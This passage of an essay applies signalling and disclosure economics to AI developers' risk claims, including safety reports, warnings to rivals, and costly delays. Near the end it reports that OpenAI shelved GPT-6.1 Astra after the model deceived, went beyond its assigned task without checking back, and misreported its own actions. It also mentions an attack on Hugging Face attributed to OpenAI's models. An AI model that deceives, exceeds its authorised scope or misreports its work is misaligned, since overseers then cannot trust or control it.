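Messages became less informative as the stake grew, as the theory predicts. But at every stake except the smallest, senders revealed more and receivers trusted them more than predicted.

At the largest stake, 332 of the 580 messages were "9". For those messages, the secret number averaged 5.96 and receivers' responses averaged 6.61, so receivers discounted the exaggeration, but not enough. Only 31 messages were "1", and the secret number for those averaged 2.87, so the claim against the sender's interest was again more informative. Receivers averaged 65.8 points a round, but could have expected 71.6 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Senders benefited from the receivers' trust, earning 36.9 points instead of the predicted 29.5.

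Cai and Wang explain the pattern by sorting players into types. Some senders tell the truth, and others add the stake to the secret number, hoping the receiver is gullible. Some receivers believe the message, and others subtract the stake. Of 80 messages of "5", 35 came from senders whose secret number was 1. Players showed no sign of learning to babble in a session of 31 rounds.

A company's communications staff have more practice than undergraduates, and more money at stake. *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) found that exaggeration increased over time in a different game, where two senders had private preferences. Warnings about AI also usually come in sentences rather than numbers. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* points out that most of these experiments make senders describe a number with a number, which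 may itself encourage exaggeration.

### Speaking to two audiences

Farrell and Gibbons use the term "mutual discipline" for cases like the firm that is honest with its bond raters and its union only when it speaks to both at once. They call the reverse "subversion", where the claimant would tell one audience the truth in private but not with the other present. They also proved that a claimant who can be honest with each audience separately can be honest with both together.

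*How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) extended Sobel and Crawford's model in the same direction. If the claimant cares equally about two audiences, how precisely it can inform them in public depends on its average stake. Suppose a developer wants customers to act as if the risk were 0.2 lower than it is, and wants legislators to act as if it were 0.2 higher, perhaps to get rules that burden its rivals. In private, it could tell each audience only that the risk was "low" or "high", and for customers "low" would cover the bottom 90% of the scale. In public, the two stakes cancel, so the developer can report the exact risk.

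If customers take danger as a sign of power, as Serazio suspects, the developer has a stake in overstating the risk to both audiences. The average stake is then 0.2, and the public statement is as coarse as the private ones. Subversion is also possible. A developer with no stake in misleading its safety inspectors could tell them the exact risk in private. If it also wanted customers to act as if the risk were 0.5 lower, its average stake in public would be 0.25, and a single statement to both audiences would convey nothing.

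### Why declaring a stake can make advice worse

The discussion so far has assumed that the audience knows the speaker's stake, but people who argue about AI companies disagree even about its direction. *Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008) cites theoretical results against solving this by making speakers declare their interests. Morgan and Stocken (2003) showed that revealing a bias can reduce communication when its size is uncertain, and Li and Madarasz (2008) showed that it always does when the direction is uncertain.

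Suppose a claimant wants the audience to act on a risk figure either 0.25 above the true risk or 0.25 below it, with equal probability, and the audience does not know which. In one equilibrium, the audience acts on 0.69 after hearing "high" and 0.31 after hearing "low". The midpoint of these is 0.5, so the claimant says "high" when the figure they want the audience to act on is above 0.5. A claimant who wants alarm therefore says "high" when the true risk is above 0.25, and one who wants calm says it only when the true risk is above 0.75. The true risk then averages 0.69 when the claimant says "high", as the audience assumed.

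Now the claimant declares that it wants to alarm the audience. The audience knows that such a claimant says "high" for any risk above 0.25, so it lowers its responses to 0.63 for "high" and 0.13 for "low". The halfway point between them drops to 0.375, and the claimant starts saying "high" for any risk above 0.125. The audience discounts again, which halves the cut-off again, and this repeats until the claimant always says "high" and the word carries no information about the risk.

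This argument assumes that the audience was already allowing for a hidden stake. Listeners who had never suspected one might gain from the declaration, if they knew how much to discount. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people do not discount enough. Participants guessed quantities such as the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who knew more. The experimenters paid the advisers more when the guess was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this arrangement gave more biased advice than those who did not.

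Disclosure can leave the listener worse off. Suppose a jar holds $20. Without disclosure, the adviser says $22 and the listener guesses $22, which is $2 too high. With disclosure, the adviser says $25 and the listener takes off $2 as a precaution, so the guess is $3 too high.

Cain and colleagues give two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure. One is strategic, as advisers inflate their advice to offset the discount they expect listeners to apply. The other is moral licensing, as advisers feel less obliged to hold back once listeners have been warned. A follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), examines both. Listeners also have trouble ignoring a number they have heard. Cain's dissertation describes an experiment in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the result as a year, and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated.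 The meaningless year strongly influenced their guesses. If an arbitrary year can have that effect, an extinction probability probably sticks in the mind even after its author admits to an interest.

Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reports that Koch and Schmidt found less bias after disclosure when listeners got feedback and advisers could form reputations, and that Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt told advisers a very narrow range for the true value, so much of the biased advice fell outside it and was plainly false. In Cain and colleagues' experiments the range was wide, so a biased adviser could pass for an honest one.

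Cain has an interest in defending his own experiments, but his objection is about how the rival studies worked, and Church and Kuang conceded much of it in their article. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are closer to the wide range, since two honest experts can differ by a factor of a hundred. Unlike in the jar experiments, nobody reveals the right answer at the end of the round.

People still need to know about stakes to decide whom to ask and which conflicts to forbid, so this is no reason to keep them secret. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, note that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. Cain and Banker worry most that disclosure will replace efforts to remove the conflicts. When a developer opens a risk report by acknowledging its commercial interest, its estimates are no less biased, and it may feel freer to slant them.

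### Where AI debates depart from the model

In Sobel and Crawford's model, the claimant knows the true risk, so vagueness comes only from the stake. Nobody knows the true risk of an AI catastrophe, so a listener cannot easily tell whether a vague claimant is hiding something or is unsure. In one of Cai and Wang's sessions, the sender received a reliable signal only 90% of the time and the results barely changed, but even the best-informed people in AI have a far less reliable signal.

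The model also assumes that the claimant's stake is moderate and fixed. If the true risk is 0.30, a claimant who wants alarm would still rather have the audience act on 0.35 than on 1. Some speakers don't fit this assumption. A campaigner who wanted as much alarm as possible, whatever the risk, could convey nothing about the risk along a single scale.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh argue in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, a later version of their paper, that even this speaker could say something credible by comparing two risks. Suppose a company wants its model to look as harmless as possible, cares equally about its reputation on cyberattacks and on biological weapons, and says that cyberattacks are the greater danger. An audience that started with an estimate of 0.5 for each risk would move to 0.67 for cyberattacks and 0.33 for biological weapons. The opposite claim would harm the company just as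 much, so it gains nothing by lying. If the company cared more about one reputation than the other, an audience that knew this could adjust for it, so knowing the stake helps in this case.

Wolitzky questions how robust this is, because a company that is indifferent between two claims may choose based on a small private preference unrelated to the risks. Still, a developer's ranking of its own model's dangers is probably more informative than its statement that they are all low.

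Real debates also last longer than one message. Wolitzky gives an example from Krishna and Morgan in which the claimant speaks, the conversation continues or ends at random, and if it continues the claimant speaks again. The risk of being cut off encourages candor in the first round. With a stake of 0.1, though, the extra round reduces the audience's average squared error by less than 3%.

The model's most important restriction is that the claimant cannot prove what it says. With a stake of 0.05, a claimant who could prove the exact risk would lose 0.0025, because the audience would act on the true number and the claimant would prefer it to act on one 0.05 higher. Without proof, the claimant can convey only which of three ranges the risk falls in, and its average loss is 0.018, about seven times as much. A claimant with a modest stake who does not yet know how large the risk is would therefore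 be better off with a way to prove what it says.

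## Checkable evidence, silence and warnings that rivals can hear

Some claims about AI come with evidence the audience can check. A developer whose model has found a flaw in a web browser can show the flaw to the browser's makers, who can confirm it is real. The developer can also keep the flaw to itself, so the audience can learn from a claimant's silence as well as from what it publishes.

### How silence comes to mean the worst

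The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the basic argument in 1981. Suppose everyone knows that each developer has graded its model's safety from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), that the five grades are equally common, and that publishing a grade costs nothing. Every developer wants its model to look as safe as possible. If they all stay silent, the audience assumes each model has the average grade, 3.

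A developer with a grade of 5 does better by publishing it. Once the 5s have published, the silent developers have grades from 1 to 4, so the audience assumes the average, 2.5, for each of them, and the 4s gain by publishing too. The average among the silent then falls to 2, so the 3s publish, and then to 1.5, so the 2s publish. This process, called unraveling, leaves only the 1s silent, so the audience knows that a silent developer has a 1.

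The inference from silence is reversed for a claimant who gains from alarm. If everyone knows that a campaign group has tested a model for some danger, and the group could publish the result for free, its silence suggests that it found the mildest result possible.

This argument works even if nobody is honest or fears a fine, but only if the audience knows the evidence exists, publishing it is free, and the audience judges silence as harshly as the argument assumes. Economists have studied what happens when each of these conditions fails.

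### When the claimant may have nothing to show

Ronald Dye's 1985 model drops the assumption that the claimant always has evidence. A developer that never ran a test usually can't prove that it didn't, so a developer with a bad result can stay silent and appear to have no result.

Suppose a model's safety is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and the developer has evidence of it with probability p. The developer publishes if the result is above some cut-off t and otherwise stays silent. At the cut-off it must do equally well either way, so t has to equal the audience's estimate of a silent developer. That estimate averages over two groups. A share 1 − p of all developers have no evidence, and their average safety is 0.5. A share pt are hiding a result below t, and their average safety is t/2. So

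t = [(1 − p) × 0.5 + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt],

and the solution is

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

When p is 0.8, developers withhold every result below about 0.31. When p is 0.5, they withhold everything below about 0.41.

| Chance that a developer has evidence | Developers withhold results below | Silent developers, out of 1,000 | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
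| 50% | 0.41 | 707 | 29% |
| 80% | 0.31 | 447 | 55% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 100 | 90% |

As evidence becomes more common, developers withhold a smaller share of their results, but the audience grows more suspicious of any developer that stays silent. This hurts developers that have no evidence. In the 80% case, their models have an average safety of 0.5, but the audience treats them as 0.31. Developers of the worst models, with safety close to 0, benefit from the same estimate. An untested developer would therefore gain from proving that it had run no test, if it could.

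### When publishing has a price

In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, everyone has evidence, but publishing it costs a fixed amount c, so only developers whose safety is above some cut-off t publish. With safety again spread evenly from 0 to 1, silent developers have an average safety of t/2. A developer at the cut-off gets t − c from publishing and t/2 from staying silent. These are equal when t = 2c, so a cost of 0.1 keeps every result below 0.2 unpublished. The audience correctly estimates the average safety of silent developers as 0.1, but it can't tell a developer at 0.02 from one at 0.18.

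*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) includes lawsuits, verification and the reactions of regulators and competitors among the costs of disclosure. It also gives an equation that combines Verrecchia's cost with Dye's uncertainty. If 80% of developers have evidence, a publishing cost of 0.1 raises the cut-off from 0.31 to 0.42.

Bertomeu and colleagues treat both models as special cases of one in which only the claimant knows its cost of publishing evidence. If the cost is the same for everyone, this is Verrecchia's model. If it is zero for some claimants and infinite for others, it is Dye's, since a claimant without evidence can't publish any. Letting the cost vary more freely helps explain why companies sometimes volunteer bad news. In a sample of earnings forecasts by company managers, Bertomeu and colleagues found many negative surprises, which the older models rule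 out. A company publishes bad news if its cost of doing so is low, or if it expects a penalty for staying silent. A developer that reports an embarrassing incident may therefore be more candid than its rivals, or the disclosure may simply harm it less.

### Audiences that read silence too kindly

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unraveling in a simple laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then had to act. The experimenters also asked senders what they expected receivers to do and receivers what they believed about the information.

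Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, so the chain of disclosure stopped partway. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses.

Suppose the audience always assumes that a silent developer has a safety grade of 2.5 out of 5. Developers graded 3, 4 or 5 then publish their grades, and those graded 1 or 2 stay silent. The silent developers' true average is 1.5, so the audience overrates them by a full grade on average, and the 2s have no reason to publish.

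Readers of AI safety reports get little of the feedback that made the receivers more skeptical. A reader who overestimates the result of an unpublished test may never see the actual result. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence".

### Missing and late safety reports

AI developers usually publish a safety report, called a model card or system card, when they release a new model. Readers have to trust the developer for much of it, because outsiders can't rerun tests on internal versions of a model. This makes the report weaker evidence than a software flaw that anyone can reproduce, though what it leaves out can still be informative.

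In the spring of 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported that on April 2 a spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and that a report was forthcoming. A week later Google still had not published a card. By confirming that it had results, Google gave up the excuse in Dye's model, which is that a silent party may have nothing to disclose. Under strict unraveling, readers should then have assumed the worst about the results.

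That would probably have been a mistake. By July, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) listed a 17-page card for the 2.5 series, with two pages on safety evaluations, eight on the most severe risks and half a page on outside testing. Verrecchia's model fits this better than Dye's, since writing and clearing a report takes staff time during a release. OpenAI also published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after the product came out. But a late report doesn't help anyone who had to decide whether to use the model before the report appeared.

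The forum post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* points out that OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on December 11, 2025 without a system card. Its authors think no other model clearly surpassed GPT-5.2 Pro until February 5, 2026. Their median guess is that, for at least those two months, it was the best available model at biology tasks that could also be used to cause harm. They had assumed that the three leading American developers would publish something like a model card with every leading model, and they now think they were wrong.

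The post's title claims more than outsiders could know. They knew that OpenAI had published no safety tests of GPT-5.2 Pro with the release, but not whether it had run any. OpenAI may have had bad results, good results that nobody had written up, or no separate results for this version, and outsiders could not have told which.

Published documents have gaps too. One 22-page technical report in the Future of Life Institute's July review contained nothing on safety evaluations. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the documentation of 50 models and found the largest shortfalls in safety-critical topics. The models lost 148 points in total on deception, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety. The scoring gives extra weight to safety, so models can lose more points there. This makes the ranking of topics less certain than the existence of the gaps.

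Mamirov and colleagues also found 947 different section names in the documents of five leading models and 100 model cards from the sharing platform Hugging Face. Usage information alone appeared under 97 labels. Readers can't draw conclusions from a missing section if they don't know which sections to expect.

### Can outsiders know that a test was run?

In Dye's model, p is the probability the audience assigns to the evidence existing. If outsiders know that a developer ran a particular test, p is 1 for that test, and the developer can no longer excuse its silence by seeming to have no evidence. The simplest way for outsiders to learn this is from a statement like Google's.

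A developer's earlier reports also help. For GPT-5, OpenAI described five kinds of biological-risk test and a further set run by the outside evaluator SecureBio, according to the November edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). If the report on a later model leaves out one of these tests, readers know that OpenAI was able to run it but not whether it did, because companies choose which tests to run.

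A published policy can commit a company to testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies for managing catastrophic risk against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding for a young industry. Vague wording is a bigger problem than low scores for readers trying to interpret a company's silence. Most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important steps, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company kept its commitments. By July 2026 several companies had published fuller versions, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that the policies still had "weak teeth".

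Law can make the policies themselves compulsory. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a policy, and the European Union's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to supply one to the EU's AI Office. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of safety rules, quotes the California legislature's reasoning that some developers' voluntary reporting was not "consistent and sufficient". But if a policy doesn't specify which tests the company will run, outsiders can't know which to expect, even when the law requires the company to follow the policy.

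Sometimes outsiders find the evidence first. Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems on July 16, 2026, days before OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). Because Hugging Face had already said publicly that an AI was responsible, OpenAI had much less to gain from silence than if nobody else had noticed the incident.

Fried and Sabin (2026) write in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that on September 16 OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and announced a new process for staff to report such problems. This may be an example of unraveling, because after July the public had good reason to think that more incidents existed. But the disclosure also came during September's public alarm about AI, and OpenAI may just have changed its policy.

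Anthropic went further in August, when it published a risk report describing new alignment concerns and a model it had not released (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Outsiders had never heard of the model and could not have expected test results for it, so a developer that published only what its audience already suspected would have left those results out. Either publishing the report had little downside for Anthropic or the company gained something from it.

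### The Mythos warning and Altman's reply

A warning about a dangerous capability reaches competitors as well as customers, regulators and the public. Competitors may care less about the danger than about what the warning reveals about the claimant's progress.

Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software when it announced the model on April 7, 2026. It also started Project Glasswing, a program to help the software's defenders patch their systems, and privately sent details of unpatched flaws to those who could fix them. Parts of the warning were therefore checkable in the strict sense, since a software maker can confirm a flaw in its own code.

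Governments and organizations around the world reacted with alarm to Anthropic's announcement of its new model, Mythos, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman made this claim on the Core Memory podcast two weeks after the announcement. He runs OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, and had an obvious interest in playing down the model. But a warning can be accurate even if it also works as marketing, and competitors as well as customers could infer from Anthropic's warning how good the model was.

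### A warning as news of progress

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has found verifiable evidence that its AI has a dangerous capability. The lab may be advanced, with a lead that a rival could still overtake, or less advanced. If it publishes a warning, defenders take precautions and the lab gains a reward b, which includes its own protection from an accident and any outside benefit such as a subsidy. Publishing also costs the lab k, which covers work such as validation and redaction and is uniformly distributed between 0 and C.

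The rival sees the warning and decides whether to speed up its research. If it does, the lab that gave the warning loses K_L if it is less advanced and a larger amount, K_H, if it is advanced, because an advanced lab has a more valuable lead. The rival accepts that the hazard is real, which makes speeding up less attractive because it could suffer in the same accident. But it will still speed up if it thinks the other lab has at least a probability u of being advanced. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, and a share q of the labs with such a finding are advanced.

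Take K_L = 1, K_H = 2, q = 0.6, u = 0.5, C = 6 and a reward of 2. If the rival never accelerated, every lab with a cost below 2 would warn, which is a third of each type. A warning would then have a 60% chance of coming from an advanced lab, so the rival would accelerate. If the rival always accelerated, an advanced lab's loss of 2 would cancel its reward, so only less advanced labs would warn and the rival would have no reason to accelerate. In the only stable outcome, the rival sometimes accelerates, with a probability x that keeps its belief that a warning came from an advanced lab at exactly 50%.

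To find x, imagine 100 labs with a dangerous finding, 60 of them advanced. An advanced lab warns if its cost is below b − 2x, and a less advanced one warns if its cost is below b − x. The rival's belief is 50% when both groups send the same number of warnings:

60 × (b − 2x)/6 = 40 × (b − x)/6, so x = b/4.

With a reward of 2, the rival accelerates after half of all warnings, and ten of the 60 advanced labs (17%) and ten of the 40 others (25%) warn. With a reward of 3, the rival accelerates after 75% of warnings, and 15 labs of each type warn (25% of the advanced labs and 37.5% of the others). The rival's belief stays at 50% because half of the labs that warn are advanced in both cases.

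Ding's general formula for the probability of acceleration, when q is greater than u, is

x = b/b†, where b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u),

with a maximum of 1. If q is no greater than u, warnings never cause acceleration.

In this example, the higher reward increases warnings by half, from 20 to 30 per 100 findings, but more than doubles accelerations, from 10 to 22.5. Someone who studied only the published warnings would see more of them, all accurate and from the same mix of labs, and could easily conclude that the policy had no competitive side effects.

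Some of these results depend on the model's assumptions. The belief stays at exactly 50% because the model has a single rival with a single threshold. Ding finds that if rivals have different costs of accelerating, a higher reward raises the belief somewhat, though reporting and acceleration both still rise. The model also assumes that the rival can catch up with the advanced lab. If it couldn't, news of the lead would discourage it, and advanced labs would have a reason to announce their findings.

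When the reward is no larger than K_L, there is another equilibrium in which nobody warns, because the rival would take any warning as proof that the lab is advanced. Ding argues that this silence is fragile, because a less advanced lab loses less from acceleration and so has more to gain by warning. The rival should therefore read an unexpected warning as a sign that the lab is less advanced, and not react to it.

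### Private channels, subsidies and mandates

An advanced lab would rather tell defenders about the danger without telling its rival. Suppose it can use a confidential channel that reaches fewer defenders, so that a confidential warning is worth 1.8 to the lab, while a public warning is still worth 2 before any loss from the rival accelerating. If the rival accelerates after a public warning with probability x, the lab's expected loss is 2x. The lab is indifferent between the two warnings when this loss equals the extra 0.2, so the rival accelerates after only 10% of public warnings.

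| | Reward of 2, public only | Reward of 3, public only | Reward of 2, plus a confidential channel worth 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that report | 17% | 25% | 30% (21% publicly, 9% confidentially) |
| Other labs that report | 25% | 37.5% | 32% (all publicly) |
| Rival's belief that a public warner is advanced | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the rival accelerates after a public warning | 50% | 75% | 10% |

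If the rival's belief fell because some advanced labs have moved to the private channel, the rival would stop accelerating, and those labs would go back to warning in public, where the reward is higher. In Ding's own numerical example, which uses different values, the chance of acceleration falls from 61% to 8% and the reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large.

The European Union's Code of Practice has a loosely similar reporting system. Companies that sign it report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). These reports concern harm that has already occurred, whereas Ding's warnings concern a capability that someone could misuse later.

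The private channel does better than a subsidy because paying labs to warn also encourages rivals to react. In Ding's example, a warning lets defenders cut the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, but a rival that accelerates raises it by 4. With the values above and a reward of 2, the rival accelerates half the time, so each warning lowers the risk by 1 point on average. The benefit falls to zero at a reward of 3, and above that, warnings make an accident more likely. A reward of 1.5 reduces risk the most.

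If every lab had to publish every dangerous finding, none could be withheld, but the rival would know that 60% of them came from advanced labs and would always accelerate. Each published finding would therefore raise the risk by 1 point. If the labs had to report the same findings only to the same defenders, and nothing leaked, each report would lower the risk by 3 points. These figures are illustrative, and a private channel that reached few defenders could easily do worse than a public warning.

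Ding finds one case in which voluntary public warnings are certain to reduce risk. A lab whose only reward for warning is its own protection from an accident will warn only when it expects the defenders' precautions to reduce risk more than the rival's acceleration increases it. An outsider can then infer from the warning that it does more good than harm. The inference fails if the lab also gains publicity. So if Altman was right that the Mythos announcement worked as marketing, Anthropic's decision to publish is weaker evidence that publishing made the world safer, even if every reported vulnerability was real.

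### When rivals doubt the danger

Ding's rival fully believes the warning. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, addresses the opposite problem, that a warning can look like a trick to slow competitors down. In the model, two labs each have a private system for detecting danger, and each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

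One result is a "hysteresis trap", in which both labs fear losing their place in the race and so set too high a threshold for acting on risk. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action. Another is that labs damage trust in shared evidence when they select the results that make a danger look most severe. A rival who knows that the other lab would show only its most frightening results has reason to discount them, much as readers should discount a safety report that contains only good results.

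According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself. This makes it harder for a lab that is far ahead to give a credible warning, because its rivals can't reproduce its findings. The lab could share more evidence, such as a detailed account of its tests, but in Ding's terms that would also reveal more about its progress. Warning defenders confidentially avoids this leak, but it doesn't persuade the rival to slow down.

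More openness about what rivals are doing can also backfire. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, summarizes another race model, in which firms decide whether to stop before a disaster. If each firm can quickly detect that the other has stopped, it loses little by waiting for proof, so a firm that would have stopped unconditionally may now wait for its rival to go first. When the firms trust each other moderately, more transparency can therefore destroy an agreement to stop early, and the agreement is restored only once detection is very fast.

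### What the record shows about rivals

All of these results follow from assumptions, and nobody has measured a real lab's reward for warning or its loss when a rival speeds up. On April 14, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI expanded its program of trusted access to AI for cybersecurity, possibly in response. The program had existed since February, however, and Ding cautions that public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Wider access for defenders also differs from the rush for new capabilities that makes acceleration dangerous in the model. Anthropic had published benchmark results alongside its warning, so OpenAI could see some of the progress directly instead of inferring it from the danger Anthropic described.

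There is better evidence that OpenAI reacts to news of progress in general. The company reported in September that it had started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. But those rumors didn't involve a safety warning.

The prediction that advanced labs withhold more is even harder to check, because outsiders don't see the findings those labs withhold. Ding suggests that labs file a confidential log of every evaluation with an oversight body or outside evaluator, which could then compare the log with the warnings the labs published. Investigators would also need a rival's computing and release schedules from before a warning to tell whether the rival sped up in response.

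## Costly actions and penalties for false statements

A lab that cannot show its evidence, or does not want rivals to see it, can still back up a warning by doing something expensive, such as delaying a model. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used education to explain when such an action should persuade others. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but if studying is harder for less able people, a degree can distinguish abler applicants even if the courses teach nothing useful.

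### When a delay shows sincerity

Suppose a lab warns that its next model may be dangerous and then delays it, at a cost of 10 in lost sales. A sincere lab, which believes the warning, expects to recover 6 by avoiding accidents, so the delay costs it a net 4. An insincere lab expects to recover nothing, so the delay costs it the full 10. If being believed is worth 7, the sincere lab gains 3 by delaying and the insincere lab would lose 3, so only the sincere lab delays. If being believed is worth 12, both labs delay, and outsiders can't tell from the delay whether a lab believes its warning. A costly action distinguishes the two labs only if being believed is worth more than the action costs the sincere lab and less than it costs the insincere one, which here means between 4 and 10.

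An audience that understands this will offer a smaller prize. Suppose that 50 of 100 labs are sincere, and that the prize is 12 times the audience's confidence that a delaying lab is sincere. If every lab delayed, that confidence would be 50% and the prize would be 6, which is too little to make delaying worthwhile for the insincere labs. If only the sincere labs delayed, the prize would be 12 and the others would copy them. In equilibrium, all 50 sincere labs and 10 of the insincere ones delay. The audience is then 83% confident, so the prize is 10 and no insincere lab would gain by switching. With 90 sincere labs, the prize would be 10.8 even if every lab delayed, so all 100 would delay and the audience would learn nothing from the delays.

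Even a delay that perfectly separates the labs shows only what they believe. The 6 in the example is the lab's own estimate of the accidents it will avoid, so a lab that wrongly fears its model would delay just as readily.

The 6 also includes only harm the lab itself would pay for. If outsiders would bear most of the damage, a sincere lab might recover only 1, and its delay would cost 9, almost as much as an insincere lab's. Making labs liable for accidents widens the gap again, because only a lab that expects accidents expects to pay for them.

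Liability can also support a claim of safety. Suppose a developer offers to pay for up to $1 billion of harm from its model. A developer that sees a 1% chance of $1 billion in harm expects the offer to cost $10 million, while one that sees a 10% chance expects it to cost $100 million. If being believed is worth $50 million, only the first would make the offer. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that obeying AI laws should not protect companies from liability. This commits him to much less than an offer to pay would, since he was only describing what a future law should contain.

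### Four kinds of cost

Political scientists who study threats and promises between countries classify costs by when they are incurred and whether later conduct can change them. CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, applied this classification to AI in a 2023 brief. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) used it to examine how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

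| Kind of cost | When it falls | Does later conduct change it? | Example for an AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, only a lab that breaks its word pays | A public promise to test every model |
| Sunk | Now | No | Sales lost while a finished model waits |
| Installment | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Upkeep of a system that accounts for the use of its chips |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, good conduct recovers some of it | Money in escrow that the lab gets back if it keeps a promise |

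Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs are a poor way to show restraint. A country that plans to exploit an overwhelming lead in AI has even more reason than a peaceful one to look harmless until it has that lead, so it will pay any sunk cost that the peaceful country would. A lab that asks the public to trust it raises the same problem. If trust is worth 7 to a careful lab and 20 to one that would use it to cut corners, a sunk cost of 10 deters only the careful lab.

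The problem is less serious when a lab asks everyone to slow down, because a lab that fears an accident gains more if its rivals listen. If the gain is 15 for a lab that fears an accident and 7 for one that doesn't, only the fearful lab would give up 10 to persuade them. The same sacrifice can therefore be good evidence that a lab believes its warning but poor evidence that it deserves to be trusted.

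Tying one's hands works only if someone will be able to punish a broken promise. Patell and Guest point out that a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made much richer, and that a government's aims can change after it makes a promise. Both points also apply to companies.

### Two models that companies held back

Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but did not release it, and later explained that it had not wanted to speed up the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, having permanently lost the chance to be first. On the favorable reading, the company gave up its lead when few people were watching, so waiting could do little for its reputation.

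A sacrifice is evidence of a company's sincerity only to the extent that the company expected to lose something by it. Before ChatGPT, nobody knew how popular a chatbot would be, so Anthropic may have thought it was giving up very little by not launching one. It may also have lacked the staff and computing power for a large launch. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice, for reasons that are not obvious. An action the company was forced to take is not evidence of what it believes.

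On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026), the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorized scope and one about how it reported its own actions.

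In OpenAI's favor, the company gave up a nearly finished product and admitted that its newer model behaved worse than its older one. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision before OpenAI confirmed it, which makes a publicity stunt less likely.

A skeptic can answer that a company with no fear of catastrophe might also have shelved the model, because customers don't want software that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. Shelving it also cost OpenAI fairly little. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two related models the week before, so its customers already had something new.

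OpenAI also had legal reasons for caution. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a formal investigation, announced in August, of the Hugging Face attack, and a subpoena that reached OpenAI the day after it confirmed the cancellation. Releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have been risky during that investigation. The cancellation is therefore good evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved in tests, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would give up a profitable model for the public's sake.

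### Six weeks and fourteen days

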